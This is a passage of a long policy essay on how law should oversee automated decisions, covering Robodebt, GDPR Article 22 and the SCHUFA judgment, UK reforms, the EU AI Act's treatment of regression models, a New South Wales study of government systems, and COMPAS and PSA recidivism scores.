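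Counting contestability in the grade also creates a circular problem. If a right of appeal lowers a decision's grade, an agency can avoid the stricter duties by promising an appeal, then run the appeal badly. Chaney describes an aged-care tool, possibly based on fixed rules, whose results neither assessors nor reviewers could override. A reviewer could reassess the person and enter the new information, but the same program then recalculated the result. Legislators could avoid the circularity by grading the decision as if no safeguards existed, then using the grade to decide which safeguards to require.

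### Objections

Stakes are hard to grade consistently, as the disagreement over risk ratings in the New South Wales study showed. Supporters reply that legislators can reduce the discretion by listing decisions in advance, such as bail, benefit debts and child-protection investigations, though a list can omit some decisions, as the EU's does with child protection. Supporters can also point out that judging sophistication is no easier, since Bello y Villarino and colleagues found the definitions of AI difficult to apply too. Both approaches are about equally uncertain in borderline cases, but disagreements about stakes at least concern what could happen to people.

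Critics also worry that a stakes-based rule would cover too much, because almost every important decision involves some software. techUK, a British trade association for technology companies, says most automated decision-making is low-risk, and gives faster logins as an example. Supporters answer that a stakes-based rule would exclude such uses or impose only light duties on them. The rule can also require that the software materially influence the outcome, which would exclude a word processor that prints a judge's order. Chaney would have agencies register every automated system but reserve mandatory human checks and fast reviews for high-risk uses. The supporters' reply is sound in principle, but it may be hard to agree on which uses are low-risk. techUK includes initial checks of credit eligibility among them, while the EU treats the assessment of creditworthiness as high-risk.

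A different objection is that existing law already provides enough oversight. The British government took this position when Lord Clement-Jones proposed a bill on public-sector algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*. The government cited its own data reforms and an existing transparency standard. Australian administrative law already requires automated decisions to be lawful and fair, whatever technique an agency uses.

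Robodebt is good evidence against the claim that general principles are enough, because those principles applied throughout and the scheme still ran for years. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a person with an A$2,000 debt may not be able to afford one. An assessment before launch would come early enough to prevent harm, but if officials disregarded one law, passing another is an incomplete remedy. *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* asked for rules that extend beyond AI, but also argued that the Australian government's proposals paid too little attention to enforcement. For sectors that already have strong rules, supporters of stakes-based oversight can copy the AI Act's treatment of banks and let compliance with those rules count towards the new duties.

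The hardest objection for supporters is that their argument seems to apply to human decisions too. If only the stakes matter, a judge who sets bail by intuition should face the same testing and documentation as a judge who uses a points table. Otherwise a court could avoid these requirements by no longer using the table, even if its decisions became worse. Supporters can reply that a formula repeats its errors across thousands of cases, and that an agency can test it before using it on anyone, which is much harder to do with a judge. That is a good reason to regulate formulas differently from human judgment. It also means that a stakes-based rule still needs some threshold for automation, although the threshold can be low enough to include a calculation as simple as dividing by 26.

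## The case for tying oversight to how far the machine decides

A stakes-based rule still needs some threshold for automation, and supporters of autonomy-based rules would base the whole rule on the degree of automation. They argue that a formula needs special treatment when it takes a decision away from the people who would otherwise have to make it and answer for it. A judge who sets bail has to hear the defendant, even if the judge also has a risk score. When software refuses a loan on its own, nobody has heard the applicant, and nobody at the bank can give reasons for the refusal because nobody there made the decision. A person may also notice something the formula leaves out, such as a missed payment that was the bank's mistake. On this view, oversight duties should increase as the person's part in the decision gets smaller.

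### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" has two meanings in this dispute. The AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The German Association of Actuaries takes this to mean independence from human specification, which depends on whether the model sets or changes its own logic. It accepts that insurers run regressions automatically, for instance to price policies, but it calls this an "unattended program run" rather than autonomy in the Act's sense, because experts specified the equation and the system cannot depart from it.

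Data-protection law relies on independence from human review. What matters there is whether anyone else really decides the individual case.

A fixed regression can have no control over its own rules and still decide cases without human involvement. Suppose an online lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 20%. The score starts at −3.0 and rises by 0.9 for a missed payment in the past year and by another 0.9 for less than a year in the current job. If both apply, the applicant's score is −1.2, which corresponds to a default probability of about 23%, and the website refuses her within seconds. The lender's analysts chose the inputs, checked the weights and set the cut-off, and the formula can't change any of them, but no employee sees her application. Conversely, a neural network might retrain itself every night but only suggest which applications a loan officer should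 read first, while the officer reads all of them and makes every decision.

The first sense describes the model, so a rule that relies on it is a technique-based rule. The applicant can learn whether anyone considered her case only from the second sense.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), its July response to the European Commission, uses both senses of autonomy. It argues that generalised linear models (GLMs) fall outside the definition of an AI system, partly because people configure them and they "do not operate autonomously". It also distinguishes tools that inform a human decision from tools that determine the outcome, and proposes adding fully automated underwriting in life, health and credit-related insurance to the high-risk list. If a life insurer let a fixed GLM reject applicants with no human review, that proposal would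 cover the system, but the argument about GLMs would exclude it. The association's own summary, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), has the same tension. It first says that classification should not depend on statistical complexity, then asks for a list of statistical methods to be excluded.

The association could avoid the contradiction by insisting that a person review each case. But it also wants the Commission to accept sign-off by an insurer's actuarial function as meaningful human oversight. An actuary who approves a pricing model in January may have checked the equation thoroughly, but knows nothing about the person the model rejects in June.

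### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known autonomy-based rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article applies only if three conditions are met.

The GDPR's rule first requires a decision, which the regulation doesn't define, though its preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. The decision must also be "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as any automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health or behaviour. A logistic regression on a lender's server plainly qualifies, but a sum that a clerk works out on paper probably doesn't, so even this rule has a technical minimum, though a very low one. Finally,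 the decision must have a legal effect on the person, such as ending a benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The last condition is a test of stakes, so Article 22 does not depend on autonomy alone. It would not normally cover software that picks holiday adverts with no human involvement.

The invented lender meets all three conditions, so its automated decision is prohibited in principle, even if the applicant doesn't object. The lender can make the decision only if one of three exceptions applies: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or she has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The lender must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved,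 and how useful that information is depends on how readable the model is. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

### The SCHUFA judgment

An obvious way around Article 22 is to have one company calculate the score and another make the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned this arrangement.

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with information on people's creditworthiness, including scores for how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers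 made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score itself counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered yes. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it was profiling. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that a score with such a determining role affects the person significantly, so calculating it is a decision in itself.

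This places the decision at the scoring stage, so a bank employee who later signs the refusal does not make the decision any less automated. The lender's behaviour still matters as evidence of how strongly the score affects people.

The CJEU also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have made the decision. She could not get an explanation from the bank either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

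The court's reasoning does not depend on the statistical method. The judgment describes SCHUFA's work as "mathematical and statistical procedures" that assign a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assume she will behave as they did. That description fits both a points table and a neural network. The CJEU's press release is no more specific, calling scoring a "mathematical statistical method". German banks may be right that their regressions are not AI systems, but that would make no difference here.

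The judgment is less helpful for scores with a moderate influence. A low score that leads to refusal in almost all cases is clearly influential enough, but the CJEU set no minimum, so it's unclear whether the judgment applies if a lender accepts a third of the applicants with low scores. The judgment also didn't ban credit scoring. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides an exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates only the use of scores, not their calculation.

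### The law in December 2026

Article 22 still applies in the EU in its original form, but the European Commission wants to change it. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, is the data-protection half of the Digital Omnibus, separate from the AI Act amendments. According to *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Arendt, the proposal would permit an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if the decision could be taken some other way. A refused applicant can currently argue that automation wasn't necessary because the lender could have employed a loan officer, and the proposal would remove that argument. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions.

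National governments seem less keen. The first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, which represents them, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarizes that position's changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. The Commission's wording could still return in final negotiations, which have to wait until the European Parliament settles its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

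The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after Brexit, but on 5 February 2026 section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British Article 22. Mondaq's *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* explains that the restriction now covers only significant decisions that rest wholly or partly on special category data. With other personal data, a company may automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets her make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets her contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts it among the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. The invented lender would therefore need an exception to operate in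 Frankfurt but not in London.

The British rules have lighter consequences but define more carefully what triggers them. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

### Signatures and influence

The word "meaningful" matters because an agency could otherwise get around the rule with a nominal signature. Suppose it gives a clerk 400 files in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds per file, and each file has a score at the top and a button marked "approve recommendation". If the law only requires that a person take part, the agency has avoided it by paying one clerk. The people in the files may be worse off than under full automation, because they lose the right to demand a proper human review.

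LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that under data-protection law, human review both determines whether a decision is solely automated and is itself a compliance task. This creates an incentive to provide poor human review, because that is the easiest way to avoid the duties attached to solely automated decisions. LOTI advises that review must be more than "a token gesture" and that reviewers must be competent.

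Supporters reply that a rule can test how much the machine influenced a decision instead of whether a person was present. In SCHUFA, the court did this by considering how often a low score leads to refusal. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* notes that in the UK, anyone assessing human involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The UK's separate provisions for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply the same test when somebody reconsiders a decision. Such a test could catch the Australian aged-care tool whose reviewers could enter new facts but not override the recalculated result. The test may not stay strict, though, because the law enforcement provisions also let a minister declare by regulation that certain cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully.

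This reply mostly succeeds, I think it is fair to say, against the clerk with 400 files.

A score's influence is harder to measure when the reviewer is really free to reject it. Suppose loan officers follow the score in 95% of cases. If they would have agreed with it in 90% of cases without seeing it, the score has probably changed about one decision in 20. If they would have agreed in only 60%, it has changed about one in three. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator has to find out what the officers would have decided on their own, perhaps by having them record a provisional decision before they see the score. Researchers also have to measure how strongly judges and call screeners follow scores.

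A score's influence also depends on who uses it. A vendor might sell the same points table to 20 counties, and officials in one might let it decide nearly every case while those in another ignore it. The vendor can't know before the sale how each county will use it. An influence test is therefore a reasonable basis for duties on the agency that uses a score, but a poor one for duties a developer must meet before release.

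### Stakes against autonomy

Stakes and autonomy often rise together, but they don't have to. Each of these four cases combines them differently.

| | A person decides | The machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | A judge sets bail after seeing a PSA score | Robodebt calculates a debt and demands payment |
| **Low stakes** | An insurer's software groups past claims, and staff use the groups when they set premiums | A streaming service picks a listener's next song |

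The Actuarial Association of Europe uses the insurance case to argue that using AI in one step of a process should not make the whole process high-risk. The stakes in that case are low only as long as staff actually set the premiums. The choice of song is trivial for the listener, but perhaps not for a musician whose income depends on such choices.

A system's position on either axis doesn't depend on its technique. Robodebt used division and the PSA uses a points table, while grouping claims and recommending songs are typical jobs for machine learning. A rule based on technique could easily cover those two machine-learning tasks and miss Robodebt and the PSA.

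Stakes-based and autonomy-based rules lead to the same result for Robodebt and the insurance claims, but not for the other two cases. A rule based on autonomy alone would put heavier duties on the song than on the bail score. That can't be right, which is presumably why both Article 22 and its British replacement also require a significant effect.

The disagreement over the bail score is harder to resolve. A score can do a lot of harm without deciding a case, even when the defendant has the judge, hearing and lawyer that supporters of autonomy-based rules can point to. If it changes the decision in 3% of 100,000 hearings, it affects 3,000 defendants, and nobody can tell which ones. If the score overstates the risk in that area, most of those changes will be towards jail, and a judge who sees one defendant at a time has little chance of noticing.

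The system's autonomy is probably more useful for choosing which oversight duties apply than for deciding whether any do. A right to human intervention is valuable to an applicant whom a website has refused, but adds little for a defendant who is already before a judge. Both need someone to have tested whether the score is accurate.

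## Can a law draw a workable line between AI and simple statistics?

A technique-based rule needs a definition that lenders, agencies and courts can apply before anyone comes to harm. The EU has tried two definitions. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a list of AI techniques that plainly covered logistic regression. Under the law that legislators passed in 2024, the test is instead whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. Banks and civil-liberties campaigners have since drawn opposite conclusions from the official guidance on that word about whether the same kind of credit score counts as AI.

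### From a list of techniques to a test of inference

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act defined an AI system as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions and was developed with a technique listed in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, "statistical approaches", Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. This test was easy to apply to a regression, but it also covered software that a shop uses to order bread based on last month's average sales.

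Legislators removed the annex. As Bello y Villarino and colleagues note, part of the list survives in recital 12, a passage of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but not statistical ones. The omission helps the banks a little but doesn't settle the matter, because fitting a regression to past cases by computer is also a way of learning from data.

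The final definition, in Article 3(1), closely follows the OECD's, and the Commission divides it into seven elements. The table applies these elements to the invented online lender's score, assuming a computer found the weights in its formula by fitting a logistic regression to 50,000 old loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". The last column gives the German Association of Actuaries' view of generalised linear models (GLMs) as a class.

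| Element of the definition | The lender's credit score | German actuaries on GLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Met |
| Operates with some autonomy | Yes, the website produces the score by itself | Not met |
| May adapt after deployment | No, but this element is optional | Not met |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, to match the labelled outcomes | Met |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Disputed | Not met |
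| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes | Met |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes, it can lead to a refusal | Met |

The actuaries' objections on autonomy and adaptation are weak. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the definition, a system has some autonomy if a person types in the facts and the system produces an output on its own. A computer normally estimates the equation's parameters from data, even if experts specify its form, as the actuaries stress. Under the law, an AI system "may" change after deployment but doesn't have to, so a model that stays fixed can qualify.

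The remaining element is inference, which the Commission links mainly to the building of a system, when a computer derives a model from data. The Commission does not require every element to be present at every stage, so fixed weights do not by themselves take a system outside the definition. The lender's formula never changes while the website is using it, but a computer derived it from old loans.

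Recital 12 also excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Two banks could use identical scorecards, even though loan officers at one chose the points from experience and a computer at the other calculated them from past loans. The first scorecard probably falls outside the Act and the second may fall inside it, although any applicant would get the same score from both.

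### What the guidelines include and exclude

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Paragraphs 32 to 34 include supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples labelled with the right answer and applies this to new cases. The Commission mentions spam filters trained on emails people have marked "spam" or "not spam", and fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions. A credit score fitted to loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" works the same way.

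Industry groups also disagree with the Commission about other techniques. The Commission gives clustering, which sorts cases into groups without labels, as an example of a machine-learning technique, but the German actuaries want it outside the definition. The Commission also counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though people wrote down the knowledge these systems contained. The German Banking Industry Committee gives "classical expert systems" in health insurance as an example of software that is not AI.

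The banks rely on paragraph 42, which appears under a heading about improving mathematical optimisation, the search for values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. In it, the Commission excludes systems that improve such searches, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

The sentence has two possible meanings. Regression may be an example of an excluded system, in which case the lender's score is not AI. Or it may be an example of an established method that another, excluded system speeds up, in which case the paragraph doesn't exempt the score. The next sentence favours the first meaning, since it describes "those models" as able to infer but not as going beyond basic data processing. The examples favour the second. They include a weather simulation in which machine learning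 approximates the behaviour of clouds and a satellite network that uses machine learning to allocate bandwidth, neither of which involves scoring a person.

Paragraph 42 also suggests that long use may be a sign of basic data processing, which is a strange way to distinguish it from AI. Statistical parole scores date from 1928, so some of the tools that have affected people's liberty the longest would be more likely to count as basic. So would more complex models as they age. Random forests, a common kind of tree ensemble, have been around since 2001.

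Paragraph 45 adds that the excluded systems may adjust themselves to run faster or more efficiently, but do not adjust "their decision making models in an intelligent way". Paragraph 46 describes basic data processing as following fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Sorting a customer database fits that description, but a regression fitted to 50,000 loans does not, because a computer learned the weights before anyone used them.

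Under paragraph 49, a system is also outside the definition if "a basic statistical learning rule" can achieve its performance, even if the system uses machine learning. The Commission's examples are mostly averages, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean. Suppose 5% of the lender's borrowers default. A rule based on the average would give every applicant a 5% risk, so it would not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones and its AUC would be 0.5. Any useful credit score does better, so paragraph 49 would not exclude it if "basic" means something like an average.

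On a broader reading, in which logistic regression counts as a basic rule, paragraph 49 excludes the credit score, but also any neural network that predicts defaults no better than a regression. The same kind of network could then count as AI for reading X-rays but not for scoring borrowers. A vendor would have to build a regression to find out whether its neural network was legally AI, and the answer might change with the data or the measure of accuracy. A vendor could even benefit from building a less accurate network, because a basic rule would match it more easily.

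A lender also cannot look up its model on an official list, because paragraph 62 rules out both automatic determinations and exhaustive lists. Each system needs its own assessment.

### Two readings of one credit score

The day after the guidelines appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the Act does cover logistic regression. In its reading, paragraph 42 excludes regression only in the context of optimisation. Using regression to decide who is eligible for public benefits would involve adjusting a decision-making model, which paragraph 45 leaves within the Act's scope. The same reasoning would apply to a credit score.

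The appeal to paragraph 45 is not entirely convincing, because that passage concerns systems that adjust themselves, and the lender's score does not adjust itself once the website is using it. The argument works better for the building stage, when the fitting procedure keeps changing the weights until they match the old loans as well as possible.

ICCL's stronger argument rests on recital 12, under which an AI system goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL points out that any one of the three is enough. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that regression can infer but denies that it goes beyond basic data processing, which ICCL considers a contradiction of the recital. ICCL also calls the Commission's appeal to long use "bizarre" and objects to excluding a technique because of its performance.

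The German banks and insurers read paragraph 42 as a plain exclusion. In their view, the Commission classed linear and logistic regression as mathematical optimisation methods, so a stand-alone credit score based on them is not AI. The paragraph gives them some support, since it mentions regression by name and regression certainly meets the test of long use.

But the reason they give would exclude far too much. A computer fits a logistic regression by searching for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which is optimisation. It also trains a neural network by searching for weights, usually those that minimise prediction errors. If using optimisation were enough to take a model outside the Act, the Act would cover hardly any machine learning. The banks therefore need another difference between the two models, such as readability, and paragraph 42 does not mention one.

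The German actuaries are more careful, saying only that regression "may" fall outside the definition. They ask the Commission to extend that treatment to all GLMs and to generalised additive models. They acknowledge a "grey area", because the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. The European Central Bank and EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, also seem to have had doubts, since both asked legislators to take GLMs out of the high-risk class. They would have had little need to ask if everyone agreed that GLMs were not AI.

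ICCL probably has the better reading of the Act, but the banks may well be right about what the Commission meant by paragraph 42. A court would give more weight to the Act than to paragraph 42. Until a court rules, a lender can make a respectable argument for either answer and has a financial incentive to choose the one that saves money.

Clearer drafting would help, though it would replace the current difficult cases with new ones. The German banks want to exclude standalone regressions whose logic is "fully traceable and reproducible". The lasso is a form of regression that can drop weak inputs automatically during fitting. The finished formula may be short and readable, but the banks treat data-driven selection of inputs as a possible sign of AI. A regression with 3,000 inputs poses the opposite problem, since people may have specified every input and still be unable to follow the result.

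A simpler line would include every model whose weights a computer found in data. Developers would know whether their model counted as AI, and the shop that orders bread would still be exempt from the high-risk rules because its use is not on the Act's list. The lender's regression would clearly count as AI. Harmful rules that people write by hand, such as the division by 26 in Robodebt, would not be covered.

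### The dispute from 2025 to 2026

The unclear wording may come from a disagreement inside the Commission. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, before the guidelines were ready. Three days later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission's departments were divided over whether the Act should cover logistic regression, which lenders widely use for credit scoring. The disagreement had delayed the guidelines.

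The Commission published the guidelines the next day. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, wrote that they exclude logistic regression, as the financial sector had asked. MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* also describes banks as seeking this exclusion to escape the law.

Lawyers with no apparent stake in the outcome were less certain. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples of what is in and out of scope, and said only that regression methods "could" fall outside.

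The German banks and insurers nevertheless assumed in their planning that their regressions were exempt. By April 2026 they feared that the Commission's AI Office was reconsidering, and they said some national supervisors had also struggled to interpret the definition. They argued that a change would upset firms' existing investment and compliance decisions. The Commission does not seem to have publicly reversed its position. In October 2026 its *AI Act* web page still referred readers to the existing guidelines for help determining the law's scope.

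A second set of guidelines might have cleared up the matter. The Act required the Commission to explain by February 2026 which AI systems are high-risk, but it missed that deadline. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released drafts for consultation on 19 May. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 23 June and that the Commission intended to finalise the text afterwards. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

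In the drafts, the European Commission classifies systems by what their makers intend them to do. Its examples include an AI system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number for use in mortgage decisions. The lender's regression does much the same job, but the Commission does not mention regression in the passages on credit scoring. It assumes there that the tool is an AI system, which is the point in dispute. In a life insurance example, the software relies on mortality tables, which are far older than computers. This suggests that a traditional method does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, but here too the Commission assumes that the software is AI.

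Under the drafts, a developer could not avoid the high-risk duties by splitting its software into modules, because the Commission would assess linked AI systems that together influence a decision as a single system. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that banks' models for calculating capital requirements would typically stay outside the credit-scoring category unless the banks also use them to assess applicants. The firm still expects the drafts to leave many of the sector's difficulties unresolved.

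Legislators had a more direct opportunity in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Central Bank and EIOPA had wanted to use for an exemption. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, does not include the exemption. It rewrites the Act's definition of a safety component and adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but does not change the definition of an AI system. The changes to Article 6, which governs high-risk classification, also concern safety components. None of the regulation's 47 recitals, which explain the changes, mentions regressions or GLMs.

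One recital lists the risks that the high-risk duties address, including bias, poor accuracy, unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A short regression is more transparent and predictable than a complex model, but it can still be biased or inaccurate.

Banks sought an exemption from the Act to save money, but it could make discrimination harder to find. The new Article 4a lets developers of AI systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. If the lender's regression is not an AI system, the lender cannot rely on that permission and would need another legal basis to run the same test.

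Even a ruling that regressions are AI might not affect the lender for some time. The high-risk duties for credit scoring start only in December 2027, partly because the technical standards are late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A grace period also exempts systems lawfully on the market or in service before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether refitting the same formula to newer loans is a significant change, so models that lenders refit every year or two could lose the exemption.

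### The systems that the line leaves out

A definition of AI that is hard to apply can still be useful if it covers most of the systems that could do serious harm. Bello y Villarino and colleagues' study of New South Wales is a rare attempt to check this against a government's actual systems.

The data began with a survey for the state's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies. Researchers asked every state department and agency, and every local council, about tools that fully or partly automate decisions affecting the public, with or without AI. The ombudsman's office later checked and expanded the answers, which produced a combined list of 266 systems. Bello y Villarino and colleagues removed the local councils' systems and any that agencies had only planned or had already abandoned, leaving 163.

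One researcher then rated whether each system met the EU's definition of AI, whether its use was high-risk under the EU's Act, and whether it posed "potentially elevated risk" under the state's own framework. The researcher spread the three sets of ratings over several weeks to reduce the influence of earlier ratings. For 113 systems, the descriptions were good enough to answer the questions about AI and the state's risk criteria.

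| | Not AI under the EU definition | AI under the EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| **No elevated risk** | 34 | 30 |
| **Potentially elevated risk** | 29 | 20 |

An official who knew only whether a system was AI would have learned almost nothing about its risk. Of the 50 AI systems, 20 (40%) posed potentially elevated risk, compared with 29 of the 63 others (46%). The gap is too small to show that simple systems are riskier, but a law limited to AI would have missed 29 of the 49 systems that posed potentially elevated risk, or 59%.

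The 59% figure is less precise than it looks. The ratings are based on brief descriptions, and 50 of the 163 systems were excluded because one or both answers were unclear. In the recheck of 34 risk ratings, the two researchers agreed 53% of the time, while random guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 33% agreement. Three of the four direct contradictions concerned chatbots. Nobody independently repeated the classification of systems as AI or not, which is the harder task, judging by ICCL and the banks.

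"Potentially elevated risk" is also easy to meet. A system qualifies if it shows any one of the six indicators in the state's framework, which include influence on an administrative decision, use of sensitive data and poor explainability. The 29 exempt systems include a tool that helps manage defendants in a drug court, where a mistake could be serious, but also one that processes food licences in bulk. The EU's list of high-risk uses is somewhat narrower. Of the 104 systems that the researchers could rate under both sets of criteria, 43 met the state's and 35 met the EU's, and 76 received the same rating under both. Since the table uses the state's criteria, the 59% figure is not an estimate of how many high-risk uses the EU's own definition misses.

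The sample also includes no police systems, the area where evidence on this subject is most needed, because the ombudsman has no authority over the police. It covers tools from prisons and courts, but not any that police might use to predict who will offend.

The exempt systems are mostly not regressions. Agencies described more than 20 of them in terms such as "rule-based" or "automated decision trees". Even if all the rest were regressions, and ICCL is right that the Act covers those, at least 21 of the 49 riskier systems, or 43%, would still be outside it. Covering logistic regression would therefore close only a small part of the gap in New South Wales, though it would probably close much more in consumer lending, where regression is common.

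It is unclear whether all the rule-based systems are exempt. One applies a sequence of rules to check pathology orders and bills for anomalies. From that description, it is hard to see how it differs from the expert systems that the Commission counts as AI. If some of these tools do qualify, the definition would miss a smaller share, but agencies would have another boundary to argue about.

Agencies would have a reason to argue that their systems are exempt. Bello y Villarino and colleagues point out that calling a system AI creates extra work for public servants and may expose them to outside scrutiny. It can also discourage an agency from replacing old rules with a model that works better. The German actuaries worry about the opposite effect, that equal duties for simple and complex models would push firms towards complex ones. Both concerns are plausible, and which one matters more depends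 on whether the simple tool is better.

New South Wales tells officials to apply its AI framework whenever they are unsure whether it applies. This is a sensible default for an internal policy, but it would be harder to impose on private companies that face fines. It also depends on officials recognising that a case is doubtful. A supplier can add machine learning to a rule-based product in a routine update, and the official who approves the update may not realise that the tool now needs an assessment.

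## Do complex models predict reoffending better, or err differently, than simple ones?

A law that exempts simple tools would be easier to defend if those tools made fewer or less harmful mistakes than complex ones. Recidivism is a good test case because researchers have fitted many kinds of model to the same criminal records, and a long dispute over one score in Florida has made an unusual amount of data about its errors public.

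### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

The disputed score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

Broward County, Florida, used the COMPAS software mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the non-profit newsroom's account of its 2016 investigation, explains that most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived in jail. COMPAS then scored them from 1 to 10 separately for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

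It is unclear how complex COMPAS is, because its formula is a trade secret. COMPAS takes its input from 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk assessment tools. Its developer, equivant, answered a similar claim in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, stating that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the other questions concern a person's needs. If that is right, COMPAS is much simpler than its reputation suggests. Under a technique-based rule, a regulator would have to determine how complex COMPAS is before knowing which duties applied.

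The PSA's formula is public, so there is no such doubt about it. It uses nine facts, which cover age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past sentences and missed court dates, but not friends, family or work. Four of the facts go into the score for missing court, seven into the score for a new arrest and five into the score for a new violent arrest. Courts see the violent arrest score only as a flag that is present or absent.

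APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error. A sum simple enough to do by hand therefore has to run on a computer, and would meet the "machine-based" part of the EU's definition of an AI system.

### ProPublica's findings and the developer's reply

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept only those scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. To calculate error rates, ProPublica used 7,214 people, treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

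| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flags that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk, while among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely not to have been flagged.

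Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally accurate for both groups, a property called predictive parity. The last row of the table supports this; if anything, flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises a related point from other critics, that comparing false positive rates can mislead unless one also considers how many people in each group reoffend.

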